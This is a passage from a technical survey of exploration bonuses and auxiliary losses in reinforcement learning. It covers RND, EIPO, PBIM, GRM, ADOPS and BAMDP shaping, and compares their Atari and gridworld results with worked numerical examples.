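Burda and colleagues also noticed that their RND agents showed a behavior they called "dancing with skulls." Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept returning to things that could kill it. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved in and out between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in Pitfall! behaved similarly.

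Their tentative explanation is that dangerous situations are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. An agent that stands on safe ground for a thousand steps gives f̂ a thousand similar screens to learn from, while a jump over a skull gives it only a few. The training setup may also have contributed, because the return from the score stopped at the end of a game but the return from bonuses continued into the next one. An agent that died therefore lost only the time it needed to get back to an interesting place. The designers chose this because an agent that loses all future bonuses when it dies may avoid risky but promising moves.

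The paper doesn't measure the habit's effect on the score. The habit began after an agent had collected the points it knew how to get, though it may have kept the agent from looking for more. These agents still scored far more than agents without a bonus, so the bonus distracted them but didn't dominate the task objective.

In the same game, the bonus could also be too weak. To finish the first level, the agent has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors. Opening nearer doors gives points immediately, and the novelty bonus for keeping the keys was too small to make up for those points. The agents found the right strategy only rarely, by chance.

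### Sixty games under one training setup

By 2019, it was hard to tell how much the bonuses had contributed, because new ones often came with a different learning algorithm and more training. For instance, the pseudo-count agent had reached its best score within 100 million frames, while most of the RND experiments ran for 1.97 billion.

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues added each of several bonuses to the same strong agent, Rainbow, and trained each version for 200 million frames. They tuned every bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, as was standard practice. Their follow-up, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), extended the comparison to 60 games and included Noisy Networks, which explores by adding random noise to the network's parameters and uses no bonus. Some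 of the final scores follow.

| Game | ε-greedy, no bonus | Pseudo-counts | ICM | RND | Noisy Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 15,470 | 11,821 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 4,936 | 3,232 | 9,719 |
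| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 12,133 | 11,595 | 2,675 | 9,556 |
| Up'n Down | 38,976 | 14,959 | 24,751 | 22,560 | 43,346 |

The bonuses helped a lot on Montezuma's Revenge, where pseudo-counts did about as well as the newer RND. On the six other games with rare rewards, ε-greedy scored about the same as the bonuses, except on Gravitar, where it scored clearly higher. Across all 60 games, RND scored higher than ε-greedy in 25 and lower in 34, while pseudo-counts scored higher in 18 and lower in 41. Many of these differences are small enough to be noise. Noisy Networks scored higher than ε-greedy in 44 games.

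The 2019 paper describes bonuses as generally detrimental in games where exploration is easy. The later paper makes the milder claim that RND and ICM consistently match ε-greedy on such games without beating it. But RND's final scores were well below ε-greedy's on both Seaquest and Space Invaders.

Tuning might have caused the poor results, since a bonus weight chosen for Montezuma's Revenge may be too large for a game where points are common. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned pseudo-counts and RND on five other games. Scores improved on those five, but neither bonus did better on other easy games. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the games with rare rewards either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

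They suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. It stores past experience and can replay an important moment many times, so it can learn from a rare reward without visiting it often. They conclude that researchers had credited bonuses with progress that came largely from stronger learning algorithms, and that good results on a single game had hidden this.

The reassessment tested RND's bonus without the other techniques in the original system, such as separate value estimates for score and bonus, so its results are weak evidence about the complete system. The RND agent's score on Chopper Command looks as if the bonus dominated the game's reward, but the loss could also have come from slower learning, and the papers don't report how much bonus the agents collected.

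### Why a bonus misleads

A novelty bonus can slow learning because the bonus keeps changing. Morere and Ramos (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* that the agent's value estimates combine a fixed task reward with a shrinking bonus, so the estimates take more data to learn.

Old bonuses also remain in these estimates. Suppose bonuses have raised the estimated value of a dead end to 1 and have since run out. If each visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the true value, which is 0, an agent that always picks the highest estimate will visit the dead end 22 times before it turns to a task action valued at 0.1. Estimates for the states on the way there also contain the old bonus, and they can fall only after the dead end's own estimate has fallen. Morere and Ramos warn that agents can get stuck moving between neighbouring states for this reason. Lowering the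 bonus's weight doesn't help immediately, because it affects only future rewards.

Differences in scale also make novelty bonuses hard to weight. In Ali Taïga and colleagues' tests of the same agent on Montezuma's Revenge, the best weight was 0.1 for one kind of pseudo-count, 0.0005 for another, 0.005 for ICM and 0.00005 for RND, a 2,000-fold range. The size of a bonus also varies between games and over the course of training, so the original RND system divides it by a running estimate of how much the bonus returns vary. In Burda and colleagues' curiosity study, an untuned weight of 0.01 improved the average score in four of five games but lowered it from 5,020 to 3,037 in Private Eye.

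*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reports that a prediction-error bonus lowered the score in Q\*bert. The game changed too much for the model to predict it well, so almost every state earned nearly the same bonus. Such a bonus doesn't help the agent choose where to explore, but it still rewards the agent for prolonging the game.

### Distraction that fades and distraction that lasts

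A count bonus stops distracting the agent once it has visited a place enough times, but this can take longer than the training run. Suppose the bonus is β/√N after N visits, and the agent would earn 0.001 more task reward per step if it left the distracting place. The bonus falls below that amount when N exceeds (β/0.001)², which is 2,500 visits at β = 0.05 and 250,000 at β = 0.5. A weight ten times as large therefore makes the distraction last a hundred times as long, and the agent may have to go through this in many places.

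Dancing with skulls should be of this kind, since f̂ can eventually learn what a jump over a skull looks like. The paper doesn't report whether the agent stopped doing it.

The coin's bonus never falls below 0.25 times the weight. In the first section's wandering example, the threshold at γ = 0.99 was about 0.10 per step, so an agent there would toss the coin forever at any weight above about 0.4. Chen and colleagues' corridor, where objects moved in every episode, also remained a distraction, although the bonus there rewarded novelty rather than prediction error.

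One remedy, also proposed by Schmidhuber in 1991, is to reward learning progress. If the model's error on some event is eₙ before an observation and eₙ₊₁ after it, the bonus is eₙ − eₙ₊₁. Static earns no bonus because watching it doesn't improve the model's predictions. Burda and colleagues chose RND instead because measuring progress took a lot of computation at large scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to learning progress with a new method, but still describes reliable exploration near a noisy television as an open problem. It adds that if a bonus is slow to discount noise, the agent can waste much of early training on it.

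Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a related bonus, information gain, which measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. They prove that such bonuses converge to zero once the agent is certain enough. For a coin of unknown bias, the expected gain from one more toss is about 1/(2n) after n tosses, so after 100 tosses it has fallen to 0.005, while the prediction error is still 0.25. Large neural networks can only approximate the agent's uncertainty, so in practice the result depends on how good the approximation is.

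A bonus can also fade too quickly. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 proof that no bonus limited to β/N, where N is the number of visits, can guarantee near-optimal behaviour within a reasonable number of steps, and they show that information gain stays within this limit. After 100 visits, 1/N has dropped to a hundredth of its first value, and 1/√N only to a tenth. A bonus that fades more slowly is less likely to run out before the agent finds the task reward, but it distracts the agent for longer.

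## Making exploration bonuses answer to the task, 2018 to 2026

A novelty bonus fades as places become familiar, whether or not the agent has found any task reward. From 2018, researchers tried to tie the bonus more closely to the task. Some kept the bonus and the task reward separate inside the agent, some adjusted the bonus according to the task return it led to, and some subtracted the bonus after giving it.

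### Separate estimates for score and bonus

Random network distillation (RND), the bonus that beat the human average on Montezuma's Revenge in 2018, came with two value estimates, one for the game score and one for the bonus. Returns are sums, so an agent can estimate the two parts separately and add them:

V(s) = V_task(s) + λV_bonus(s)

Separating the score from the bonus leaves the agent's objective unchanged if both use the same discount factor and stop at the same time. The advantage of separating them is that these settings can differ. The RND agent discounted the score at 0.999 and the bonus at 0.99, so it could plan for distant points without also planning for distant novelty.

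A shorter horizon makes a lasting bonus less attractive, as in the first section's wandering example, but using two different discount factors creates a new problem. Suppose an agent is one step from finishing a task worth 10, and finishing ends a bonus of 0.2 per step. The agent discounts the task at 0.99 and the bonus at 0.95. Finishing now is worth 10, and finishing one step later is worth 9.9 + 0.19 = 10.09. At every step, the agent gains a little by finishing one step later, although waiting forever is worth only 3.8. Training may not settle on either finishing or waiting, because whichever one the policy chooses, the agent would gain by doing the other at the current step.

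*Adventurer* (Liu and Liu, 2025) still estimates separate advantages for the task reward and the exploration bonus, which measures how badly a network reconstructs a screen. It rescales the bonus, as the original RND system did, then adds the bonus advantage, weighted by β, to the task advantage. The designer picks β and the policy maximises a mixture of the two rewards, so the bonus can still dominate.

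Never Give Up and Agent57, two DeepMind systems from 2020, learn a family of policies with different weights on the exploration bonus instead of relying on a single weight. Their network takes the weight as an input. One policy has a weight of zero, so it is trained to maximize only the game score, but it also learns from what the more exploratory policies find. Agent57 adds a selector that chooses the next policy to play based on the policies' recent scores. It outscored the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, but needed nearly 80 billion frames, about 40 times as many as most of the RND experiments.

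### Explorers that only gather data

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) uses two policies. An explorer maximises the task reward plus a weighted bonus. A second policy learns from the explorer's recorded experience, which includes only the task rewards, so its objective stays the same even though the bonus can lead the explorer away from the task.

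*Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the idea to teams of agents. Each agent has an exploration policy that learns from the bonus and a target policy that learns from the task reward, and both influence its actions while it trains. Since the exploration policies are discarded after training, they can use information that the finished agents won't have, such as the full state of the environment.

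Some exploration methods leave out the task reward. Plan2Explore and MAX train several models of the environment and direct the agent to states where the models' predictions disagree. The agent can then use a model trained on the resulting data for new tasks. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that these methods omit the task reward because a model trained on a mixture of bonus and task reward is biased towards one goal and needs further training for any other.

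The second policy has to learn from actions it didn't choose, which is the method's weak point. If the explorer spends 99 per cent of its time in a distracting corridor, only 1 per cent of the data cover anything else. And if the second policy overrates an action that the explorer never takes, no data will correct the mistake.

Chen and colleagues tested an adapted version of this design on the Atari games where RND beats an agent without a bonus. Relative to that agent, the decoupled version scored 1.54 on average and plain RND scored 385. The 95 per cent confidence interval for RND is wide, from 86 to 757, probably because the agent without a bonus scores close to zero on some of these games. The gap is still far too large to be noise, but it may reflect the adaptation more than the design, because they built their version on PPO, an algorithm meant to learn from a policy's own fresh experience.

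### Choosing a bonus by what it does for the task

Around 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg approached the question from the other side. They treated the agent's reward as something the designer is free to choose, and asked which choice leads to the most task reward. In the definition given by *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), the optimal reward for a particular agent in a particular environment is

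r\* = the r that maximises E[task return of the agent when it learns from r]

For an agent with unlimited computation, memory and data, no reward works better than the task reward itself. The argument for using a different reward is that real agents are limited. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) summarises it: a limited agent that optimises the reward it observes will do poorly at the task, and a different reward can make up for its limits.

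Suppose an agent plans only two steps ahead in a corridor. A prize of 1 lies two steps to its left and a prize of 10 lies eight steps to its right, and taking either ends the episode. With the task reward alone, the agent takes the small prize because the large one is beyond its planning range. If each step to the right also earns a bonus of 0.6, two steps right are worth 1.2, which is more than the small prize, so the agent goes right and continues until it reaches the prize of 10.

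With the same reward, a better planner that looks 100 steps ahead would pace back and forth, which is worth 30, instead of going straight to the large prize, which is worth 14.8. The 1998 bicycle agent failed in the same way. An optimal reward fits one agent's limits, so the designer may have to find a new one whenever the agent improves.

The first practical algorithm, from 2010, adjusted the reward by following the gradient of the task return, but it worked only for agents that plan by looking ahead. The 2018 paper extended the approach to agents that learn a policy. The principle is easiest to see with a single weight λ. The agent updates its policy parameters θ with a step of size η:

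θ′ = θ + η(∇J_task(θ) + λ∇J_bonus(θ))

The designer then wants to know how a slightly larger λ would have changed the task return of the new policy:

dJ_task(θ′)/dλ = η ∇J_task(θ′) · ∇J_bonus(θ)

The weight goes up if the bonus pushed the policy in a direction that improves task performance, and down if it pushed the other way. The same calculation works for every parameter of a network that computes the bonus, so the agent can learn the bonus as well as its weight.

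*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews several successors. A 2020 method by Hu and colleagues learns weights for human-supplied shaping rewards. In their experiments, it used helpful rewards, ignored harmful ones and made some unhelpful ones useful. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) also changes the reward function itself. In a 2024 method by Ma and colleagues, a second agent learns to give the first agent extra rewards that raise its task return.

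These gradients are least useful before the agent has found any task reward, which is when exploration matters most. ∇J_task is then zero, so the formula provides no signal for raising or lowering λ. A single update also can't measure the benefit of exploration that leads to a discovery a thousand episodes later.

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) maximises the task return over the agent's whole lifetime, which covers every episode until training ends. A bonus that lowers the score early on can therefore still be worthwhile if it raises the score in later episodes. The method learns from many lifetimes on tasks drawn from a distribution, so it suits a designer who has many related tasks better than one who has a single hard game.

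The other objection is that these methods need more computation. Bahrpeyma notes that they add a second optimisation on top of the first, and that chance differences between training runs can make it hard to tell whether a change to the bonus helped. The 2014 survey mentions a similar trade-off for planners, which could instead use the same computation to plan their next action.

In return, the search selects for exactly what the designer wants. If it includes a bonus weight of zero, it can always fall back on the task reward alone, so the search has failed if the bonus still dominates.

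### A constraint on the task return

Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), the method that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes this comparison part of training. They start from a constrained problem:

maximise J_task(π) + λJ_bonus(π), subject to J_task(π) = J_task(π\*)

where π\* is a policy that is optimal for the task. Only policies that are equally good at the task qualify, and the bonus merely decides between them.

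Nobody knows J_task(π\*) in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy, π_task, on the task reward alone and uses its return instead. It then replaces the constraint with a penalty for falling short, whose price α is known as a Lagrange multiplier:

J_task(π) + λJ_bonus(π) + α(J_task(π) − J_task(π_task))

The final term doesn't depend on π, so π maximises (1 + α)J_task(π) + λJ_bonus(π). Dividing by 1 + α gives the ordinary combined objective with a bonus weight of λ/(1 + α), which is λ at α = 0 and λ/5 at α = 4.

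EIPO never changes λ itself. It changes α, with a step size β:

α ← α − β(J_task(π) − J_task(π_task))

If the mixed policy earns 3 and the task policy earns 5, a step size of 0.1 raises α by 0.2, which reduces the bonus's relative weight. α falls when the mixed policy earns more than the task policy, but it can't go below zero, so the bonus never gets more than its original weight.

Estimating both returns from scratch would take twice as much experience. EIPO instead has one policy collect data at a time and uses that data to update both, assuming that the two act similarly. It switches policies when the current stage stops improving the objective, because switching after every update made the results worse. The task policy therefore learns partly from what the mixed policy discovers, much like the second policy in the decoupled designs.

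In the corridor of moving objects from the first section, α fell for about the first half million steps, which kept the agent exploring. It levelled off as the agent began to find the task reward, then rose after about a million steps. EIPO earned more task reward than RND and slightly more than the agent without a bonus, which may have missed the goal in some runs.

Chen and colleagues compared methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They estimated the probability that one method outscores another, so two identical methods would get about 0.5. Against an agent without a bonus, RND got 0.49 and EIPO got 0.65. EIPO also got 0.59 against a version of RND whose bonus weight shrank on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose over time, which is consistent with shrinking the bonus weight, but in some it fell. In Carnival, a late drop in α coincided with a jump in the score.

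Tuning λ separately for each game didn't close the gap. On a selection of games, no single setting made RND consistently better, and the best settings were hard to predict. For example, a large bonus worked better than a small one in James Bond, even though the game is supposedly easy to explore. On the games where RND beats an agent without a bonus, EIPO averaged 436 and RND averaged 385, a difference well within the margin of error. EIPO's gains elsewhere therefore don't seem to have come with worse performance on the hard games.

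These results are good evidence that EIPO makes dominance less likely, but they can't show that its constraint always holds. The task policy is only a proxy for the best policy, and EIPO adjusts α only after a shortfall has occurred, using an estimate of its size. EIPO also has its own settings, including the starting α and step size. When Chen and colleagues kept these the same but switched to ICM, a prediction-error bonus, the improvements were less consistent. They don't know whether the bonus or the settings caused this.

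In 2025, Lee and colleagues kept the constraint but changed the reference policy. Their method, HEPO, requires the agent to earn at least as much task reward as a policy trained only on the hand-designed heuristic reward. It also drops EIPO's rule for switching between policies, which leaves fewer settings to tune.

The reference policy determines which agents the constraint can rule out. Suppose training on the task reward alone earns 6 and training on the heuristic alone earns 4. An agent that earns 5 satisfies HEPO's constraint, which requires at least 4, but not EIPO's, which requires at least 6. By the first section's definition, the heuristic may still dominate in that agent. If the task reward is so sparse that training on it alone earns 0, every policy that earns at least 0 satisfies EIPO's constraint, while HEPO's still requires 4.

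### Paying the bonus and taking it back

The 1999 theorem on shaping rewards doesn't cover novelty bonuses, which depend on the agent's past. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced PBIM, a method for converting such bonuses into potential-based shaping rewards. PBIM gives the agent its bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts all the bonus given so far.

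The subtraction has to allow for discounting. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent receives bonuses of 3, 2 and 1 before the fourth and final step. The final step takes back

3/0.9³ + 2/0.9² + 1/0.9 = 7.70

Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses are worth 3 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 5.61 and the subtraction is worth 0.9³ × 7.70 = 5.61, so the two cancel. Partway through an episode, the converted rewards still to come always add up to the negative of what the agent has already collected. No later action can change that amount, so the bonus can't affect which action is best.

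The proof assumes that a bonus never depends on the agent's later actions. RND and most other novelty bonuses meet this condition, but empowerment doesn't. Empowerment rewards the agent for being in states where its later actions can make a large difference.

PBIM can still temporarily mislead an agent. If every step gives a positive bonus and the last step takes them all back, the agent undervalues states near the end of an episode, usually including the goal. A normalised version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that both the bonuses and the final correction average zero.

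Forbes and colleagues tested both versions in a small grid world where an agent has 640 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus was the weight divided by the number of times the agent had visited a place in the current episode. Because the count restarted with each episode, the bonus never faded over training. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal at the end of training and how long training took to reach that average.

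| | Weight 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Weight 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 steps, after 2.95 million | 634.8 steps, did not converge |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 steps, after 1.46 million | 62.0 steps, after 6.07 million |
| PBIM | 37.1 steps, after 2.29 million | 634.7 steps, did not converge |
| Normalised PBIM | 36.4 steps, after 1.67 million | 51.2 steps, after 1.26 million |

In the harder setting on the right, the agent with the plain bonus reached the goal but still made detours for novelty. Normalised PBIM removed most of these detours. Plain PBIM has the same guarantee as normalised PBIM but did no better than no bonus. In the easier setting, the agent without a bonus found the shortest routes but took the longest to learn them.

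The paper suggests that PBIM's record on speed is mixed because the bonus guides exploration only until the agent learns that it will later be subtracted from its reward. In an easy environment, the agent may learn this before it has finished learning the task.

Long episodes also inflate the correction. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first of 640 steps requires a subtraction of about 615 on the last, and a longer game requires far more. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, allow the agent to repay the bonus sooner. Their method, generalized reward matching (GRM), uses a function m(t, i) that gives the share of the bonus from step i to be subtracted at step t:

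F′(t) = F(t) − Σ γ^(i−t) m(t, i) F(i), summed over all i up to t

The shares of each bonus that are subtracted must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and none may be subtracted before the bonus is given. Subtracting each bonus ten steps later, for example, turns the 615 into 1.11. PBIM is the special case in which every bonus is subtracted on the last step. At the other extreme, subtracting each bonus immediately preserves the best policy but gives the agent no guidance. In some of their tests, schedules between these extremes beat both PBIM and the plain bonus.

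### Correcting the bonus action by action

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) tested these conversions on Montezuma's Revenge with the RND bonus. PBIM and GRM did not beat the plain bonus, and neither did PIES, an older method that gradually reduces the added signal to zero. The paper's own method, ADOPS, beat the plain bonus in every version tested.

ADOPS lets the agent keep its bonus unless the bonus would change how its actions rank. It estimates the value of task rewards and bonuses separately. Suppose the policy averages 5 in task reward from some state, and one action there yields 4 but earns 3 more in bonuses than average. The action looks 2 better than average overall. Because it is worse for the task, ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 2 to put it just below average. If an action is at least average for the task but looks worse than average overall because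 it earns few bonuses, ADOPS adds enough to raise it to average.

This may explain the result on Montezuma's Revenge. Before the agent has found any points, every action has the same estimated task value, so none counts as worse for the task and ADOPS doesn't reduce any bonus. The corrections start only once the agent has some task reward to lose. PBIM, by contrast, takes back its bonuses starting with the first episode.

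ADOPS depends on the agent's value estimates. If the agent wrongly estimates that a promising route is bad for the task, ADOPS removes the bonus that might have led the agent to try it. Its guarantee therefore applies to the end of training and assumes that the learning algorithm settles only on stable policies.

### Rewards for what the agent has learned

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to taking a novelty bonus back at the end of each episode, since what the agent has learned keeps its value in the next one. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), a model in which the state includes the agent's whole history h as well as its surroundings. A potential can then measure knowledge, and the shaping reward has the familiar form

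F = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

where h′ is the history one step later. Suppose an agent faces 100 levers, one of which pays 10. If φ is the number of different levers it has tried, each new lever raises φ by 1 and repeating an old one doesn't. Once the agent has tried them all, φ stays at 100 and can no longer favour one lever over another.

For ordinary agents, they prove that this works whenever φ has an upper limit and never falls. The remaining rise in φ eventually becomes too small to give any policy an advantage larger than ε, so from then on the best policy under the shaped reward is within ε of the best for the task. The theorem holds for every ε above zero but gives no bound on how long this takes. It also excludes some familiar bonuses. The running total of a β/√N bonus, for instance, reaches about 2β√N after N visits and keeps growing without limit.

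The lever experiment matched the theory. Agents with this potential tried more levers than agents without a bonus and still settled on the one that gave the task reward. Agents rewarded for varying their recent choices kept switching between that lever and the others.

A second test used Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build enough speed to leave it. Each step gives a reward of -1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. When the agent received a direct reward for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting that reward. An ordinary potential based on that distance neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because the agent lost reward each time the car rolled back. The best results came from a potential based on the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, which doesn't fall when the car rolls back.

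The guarantee is stronger in meta-learning, where an outer algorithm trains an agent to learn new tasks quickly. Lidayan and colleagues prove that shaping rewards of this form never change which learning strategy is best, and that no other form guarantees this in every case. In their test, an agent had ten pulls on two arms that gave rewards with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Agents given a direct bonus for pulling whichever arm had first produced a reward learned to stick with that arm, even when it was the worse one. Using the same quantity as a potential sped up training and still led to the best strategy.

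A noisy television shouldn't trap such an agent either, if φ is the best accuracy its model has reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching static can't raise that accuracy indefinitely. But the designer has to find a suitable φ by hand, whereas PBIM and GRM convert an existing bonus automatically.

### What the guarantees assume

The four results promise somewhat different things, as the table shows for ordinary agents.

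| Method | Assumptions | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM | Episodes end, and no bonus depends on later actions | The best policies stay the same |
| GRM | As for PBIM, and the agent repays each bonus exactly once, never early | The best policies stay the same |
| ADOPS | Training settles on stable policies, and the correction holds at every step | The best policies stay the same |
| BAMDP potential | φ has an upper limit and never falls | The best shaped policy is eventually within ε of the best for the task |

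Bahrpeyma asks how well such guarantees hold up in real training systems, which change the potential as they learn, reuse old experience and rescale rewards. A changing potential is safe in itself. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the payments still cancel if each step uses the potential in force when the agent left the old state and the one in force when it arrived in the new one:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

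Replay buffers, which store old steps for reuse, make this harder to maintain. Suppose an agent moves from A to B and back, without discounting. The potentials were 0 at A and 1 at B during the trip, and are now 2 and 3. With either set of potentials alone, the bonuses for the round trip sum to 0. If the software updates only the potential of the state the agent arrives in, the bonuses are 3 − 0 for the first step and 2 − 1 for the second, which sum to 4. The agent is then rewarded for going in a loop, which the 1999 theorem was meant to prevent.

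Storing both original potentials with each step, or recalculating both with the current version, avoids the error. Neither method gives the learner a fixed target, because stored rewards come from many versions of the potential and recalculated rewards change with each new version. Bahrpeyma suggests keeping the potential fixed for a while and emptying the buffer before each change, which discards experience, but found no controlled study comparing these options. Algorithms that learn only from fresh experience avoid the storage problem, though their target still changes.

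Normalisation can also break the cancellation. Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 10 and later a penalty of 10, while the software divides all rewards by a running estimate of their size. If that estimate grows from 2 to 5 in between, the agent gains 5 and loses 2, a net gain of 3. Holding the scale fixed within each episode prevents this. Even then, normalising the combined reward can change the balance between task and bonus, so Bahrpeyma recommends tracking the two separately. In Chen and colleagues' Atari tests, however, RND did better when they normalised the game score.

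The proofs don't cover how a neural network learns from the resulting rewards. In theory, adding a constant to the potential makes no difference in tasks that never end, but Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it measurably affected deep reinforcement learning. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for turning any advice into a potential, and claimed a guarantee that it would not change the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that it could, and that repairing the method removed much of its benefit.

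### Does the best policy matter to an agent that never finds it?

A guarantee about the optimal policy can seem irrelevant, because agents on hard tasks usually fall well short of that policy. The experiments give this view some support. In the grid world, plain PBIM kept its guarantee but never learned to reach the goal in the harder setting. On Montezuma's Revenge, the RND bonus, which has no guarantee, did at least as well as three methods that have one. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* also identifies settings in which potential-based shaping substantially lowers performance. Optimal-reward researchers would add that a limited agent may need a reward whose optimal policy differs from the task's, as the two-step planner in the corridor did.

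One argument for guarantees is that a reward with the wrong optimum may help an agent while it is weak but mislead it as it improves, and the designer may not notice when the reward starts to mislead. In the corridor, a longer planning horizon was enough to cause this. A guarantee removes that risk for every later version of the agent, with no weight to tune.

The guarantees for PBIM and GRM also cover policies other than the best one. Every policy's converted bonuses sum to zero over an episode, so its total return equals its task return. A mediocre policy that gives up points for novelty therefore never scores higher overall than one that keeps the points. ADOPS and the BAMDP potentials have weaker guarantees, which cover only the outcome of training.

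But a half-trained agent acts on estimates of its returns, and PBIM guides exploration only while those estimates leave out the deduction that cancels the bonus. During that time, the agent can pursue the bonus much as it would without the conversion. The guarantee is therefore most useful to a designer who expects to train for longer or to move the same reward to a stronger agent. With a fixed budget and a single game, comparing the agent with one trained without the bonus is more informative.

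## Auxiliary losses and competition inside a shared network

An auxiliary loss adds nothing to the agent's return, so it can't change which policy is best. It can still change what the agent learns, because training minimises

L = L_task + λL_aux

and both losses adjust the features from which the network computes the agent's actions. If the policy ends up without features it needs, the agent plays badly even though its reward is correct.

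### UNREAL

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues made such losses common with *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016). They added three tasks to A3C, a standard agent of the time, and called the result UNREAL. In the first task, pixel control, the agent learns which actions would most change the pixels in each cell of a 20-by-20 grid covering the middle of the screen. Pixel control has its own rewards, but the agent never acts on the policies it learns from them, and learning them serves only to train the shared layers. In the second task, the agent predicts from three recent frames whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero, and half of the training examples contain a reward. The third task gives the value function extra training on recent experience.

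On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game, A3C averaged 54 per cent of an expert human's score and UNREAL averaged 87 per cent. UNREAL also matched A3C's best scores in about a tenth of the steps. Pixel control needed a weight between 0.01 and 0.1 on Labyrinth and between 0.0001 and 0.01 on Atari games, where the amount of movement on screen varies more. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that too large a weight would bias the features towards whatever changes the most pixels.

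Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a more familiar auxiliary task, reconstructing the input image, on three maze levels. It sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than plain A3C, even though they had retuned its weight for each level. They suspect that it trained the network too heavily on irrelevant parts of the image, since the objects that gave rewards were rarely in view.

### Large backgrounds and small objects

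Murphy describes the same risk for any model too small to represent its whole environment. Such a model reduces its error more reliably by predicting the background than by predicting a small moving object, even if only the object matters for control.

Suppose a screen has 1,000 pixels and the network has room for only one feature. If it leaves out the brightness of the background, its reconstruction is off by 0.1 at every pixel, for a total squared error of 10. If it leaves out the position of a four-pixel ball, the reconstruction shows the ball in the wrong place and is off by 1 at eight pixels, for an error of 8. Keeping the background therefore gives the lower reconstruction loss. If losing track of the ball adds 1 to the task loss and the reconstruction loss has weight λ, the combined loss is 8λ + 1 for a network that keeps the background and 10λ for one that keeps the ball. Keeping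 the background gives the lower combined loss once λ exceeds 0.5. This trade-off doesn't arise if the network has room for both features.

An image loss can also dominate training because of its size. Agents in the Dreamer family learn a world model that predicts future images and rewards, then train a policy on imagined episodes. An image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours contains 12,288 numbers to predict, while the reward is a single number. In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that the image loss in DreamerV2 was about a hundred times as large as the reward loss, although both had a weight of 1.

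In one task, a robot arm had to pull up a lever. The default model wrongly learned that the lever moves with the arm, so it predicted rewards even when the arm missed the lever. Raising the weight on the reward loss to 100 corrected this. On two harder tasks, pushing an object and assembling parts, DreamerV2 learned nothing useful, while a version with automatically balanced losses succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time at pushing and more than 90 per cent at assembly.

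Ma and colleagues set the balance by learning a number σ for each loss and minimising

L/σ + ln σ

The minimum is at σ = L, so each loss gets a weight of 1/L, which makes the weighted losses equal. A reward loss of 0.01 would get a weight of 100, which can make training unstable. The method therefore uses ln(1 + σ) instead, which reduces that weight to about 9.5. Losses of 100 and 0.01 become 0.99 and 0.095, so a 10,000-fold difference shrinks to about tenfold. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), a system for learning many tasks at once, uses the same formula.

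Removing the image loss altogether also gave poor and erratic results, so these failures are not clear cases of dominance. The world model needed the image loss, but at a lower weight relative to the reward loss. Balancing the two losses helped most in environments with small objects or distracting backgrounds, and made little difference where images were clean and objects prominent.

### Accurate models that plan badly

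In many model-based agents, the model is trained only to predict accurately, and a separate planner uses it to earn reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the resulting problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, and compared each model's accuracy with the reward its planner earned. On data from expert runs, higher accuracy tended to go with higher reward, but on data covering the whole range of states there was no clear trend.

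They also took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its output layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to lower the reward without making its predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while the accuracy score rose slightly. An accurate model can therefore be a poor one to plan with, though this experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

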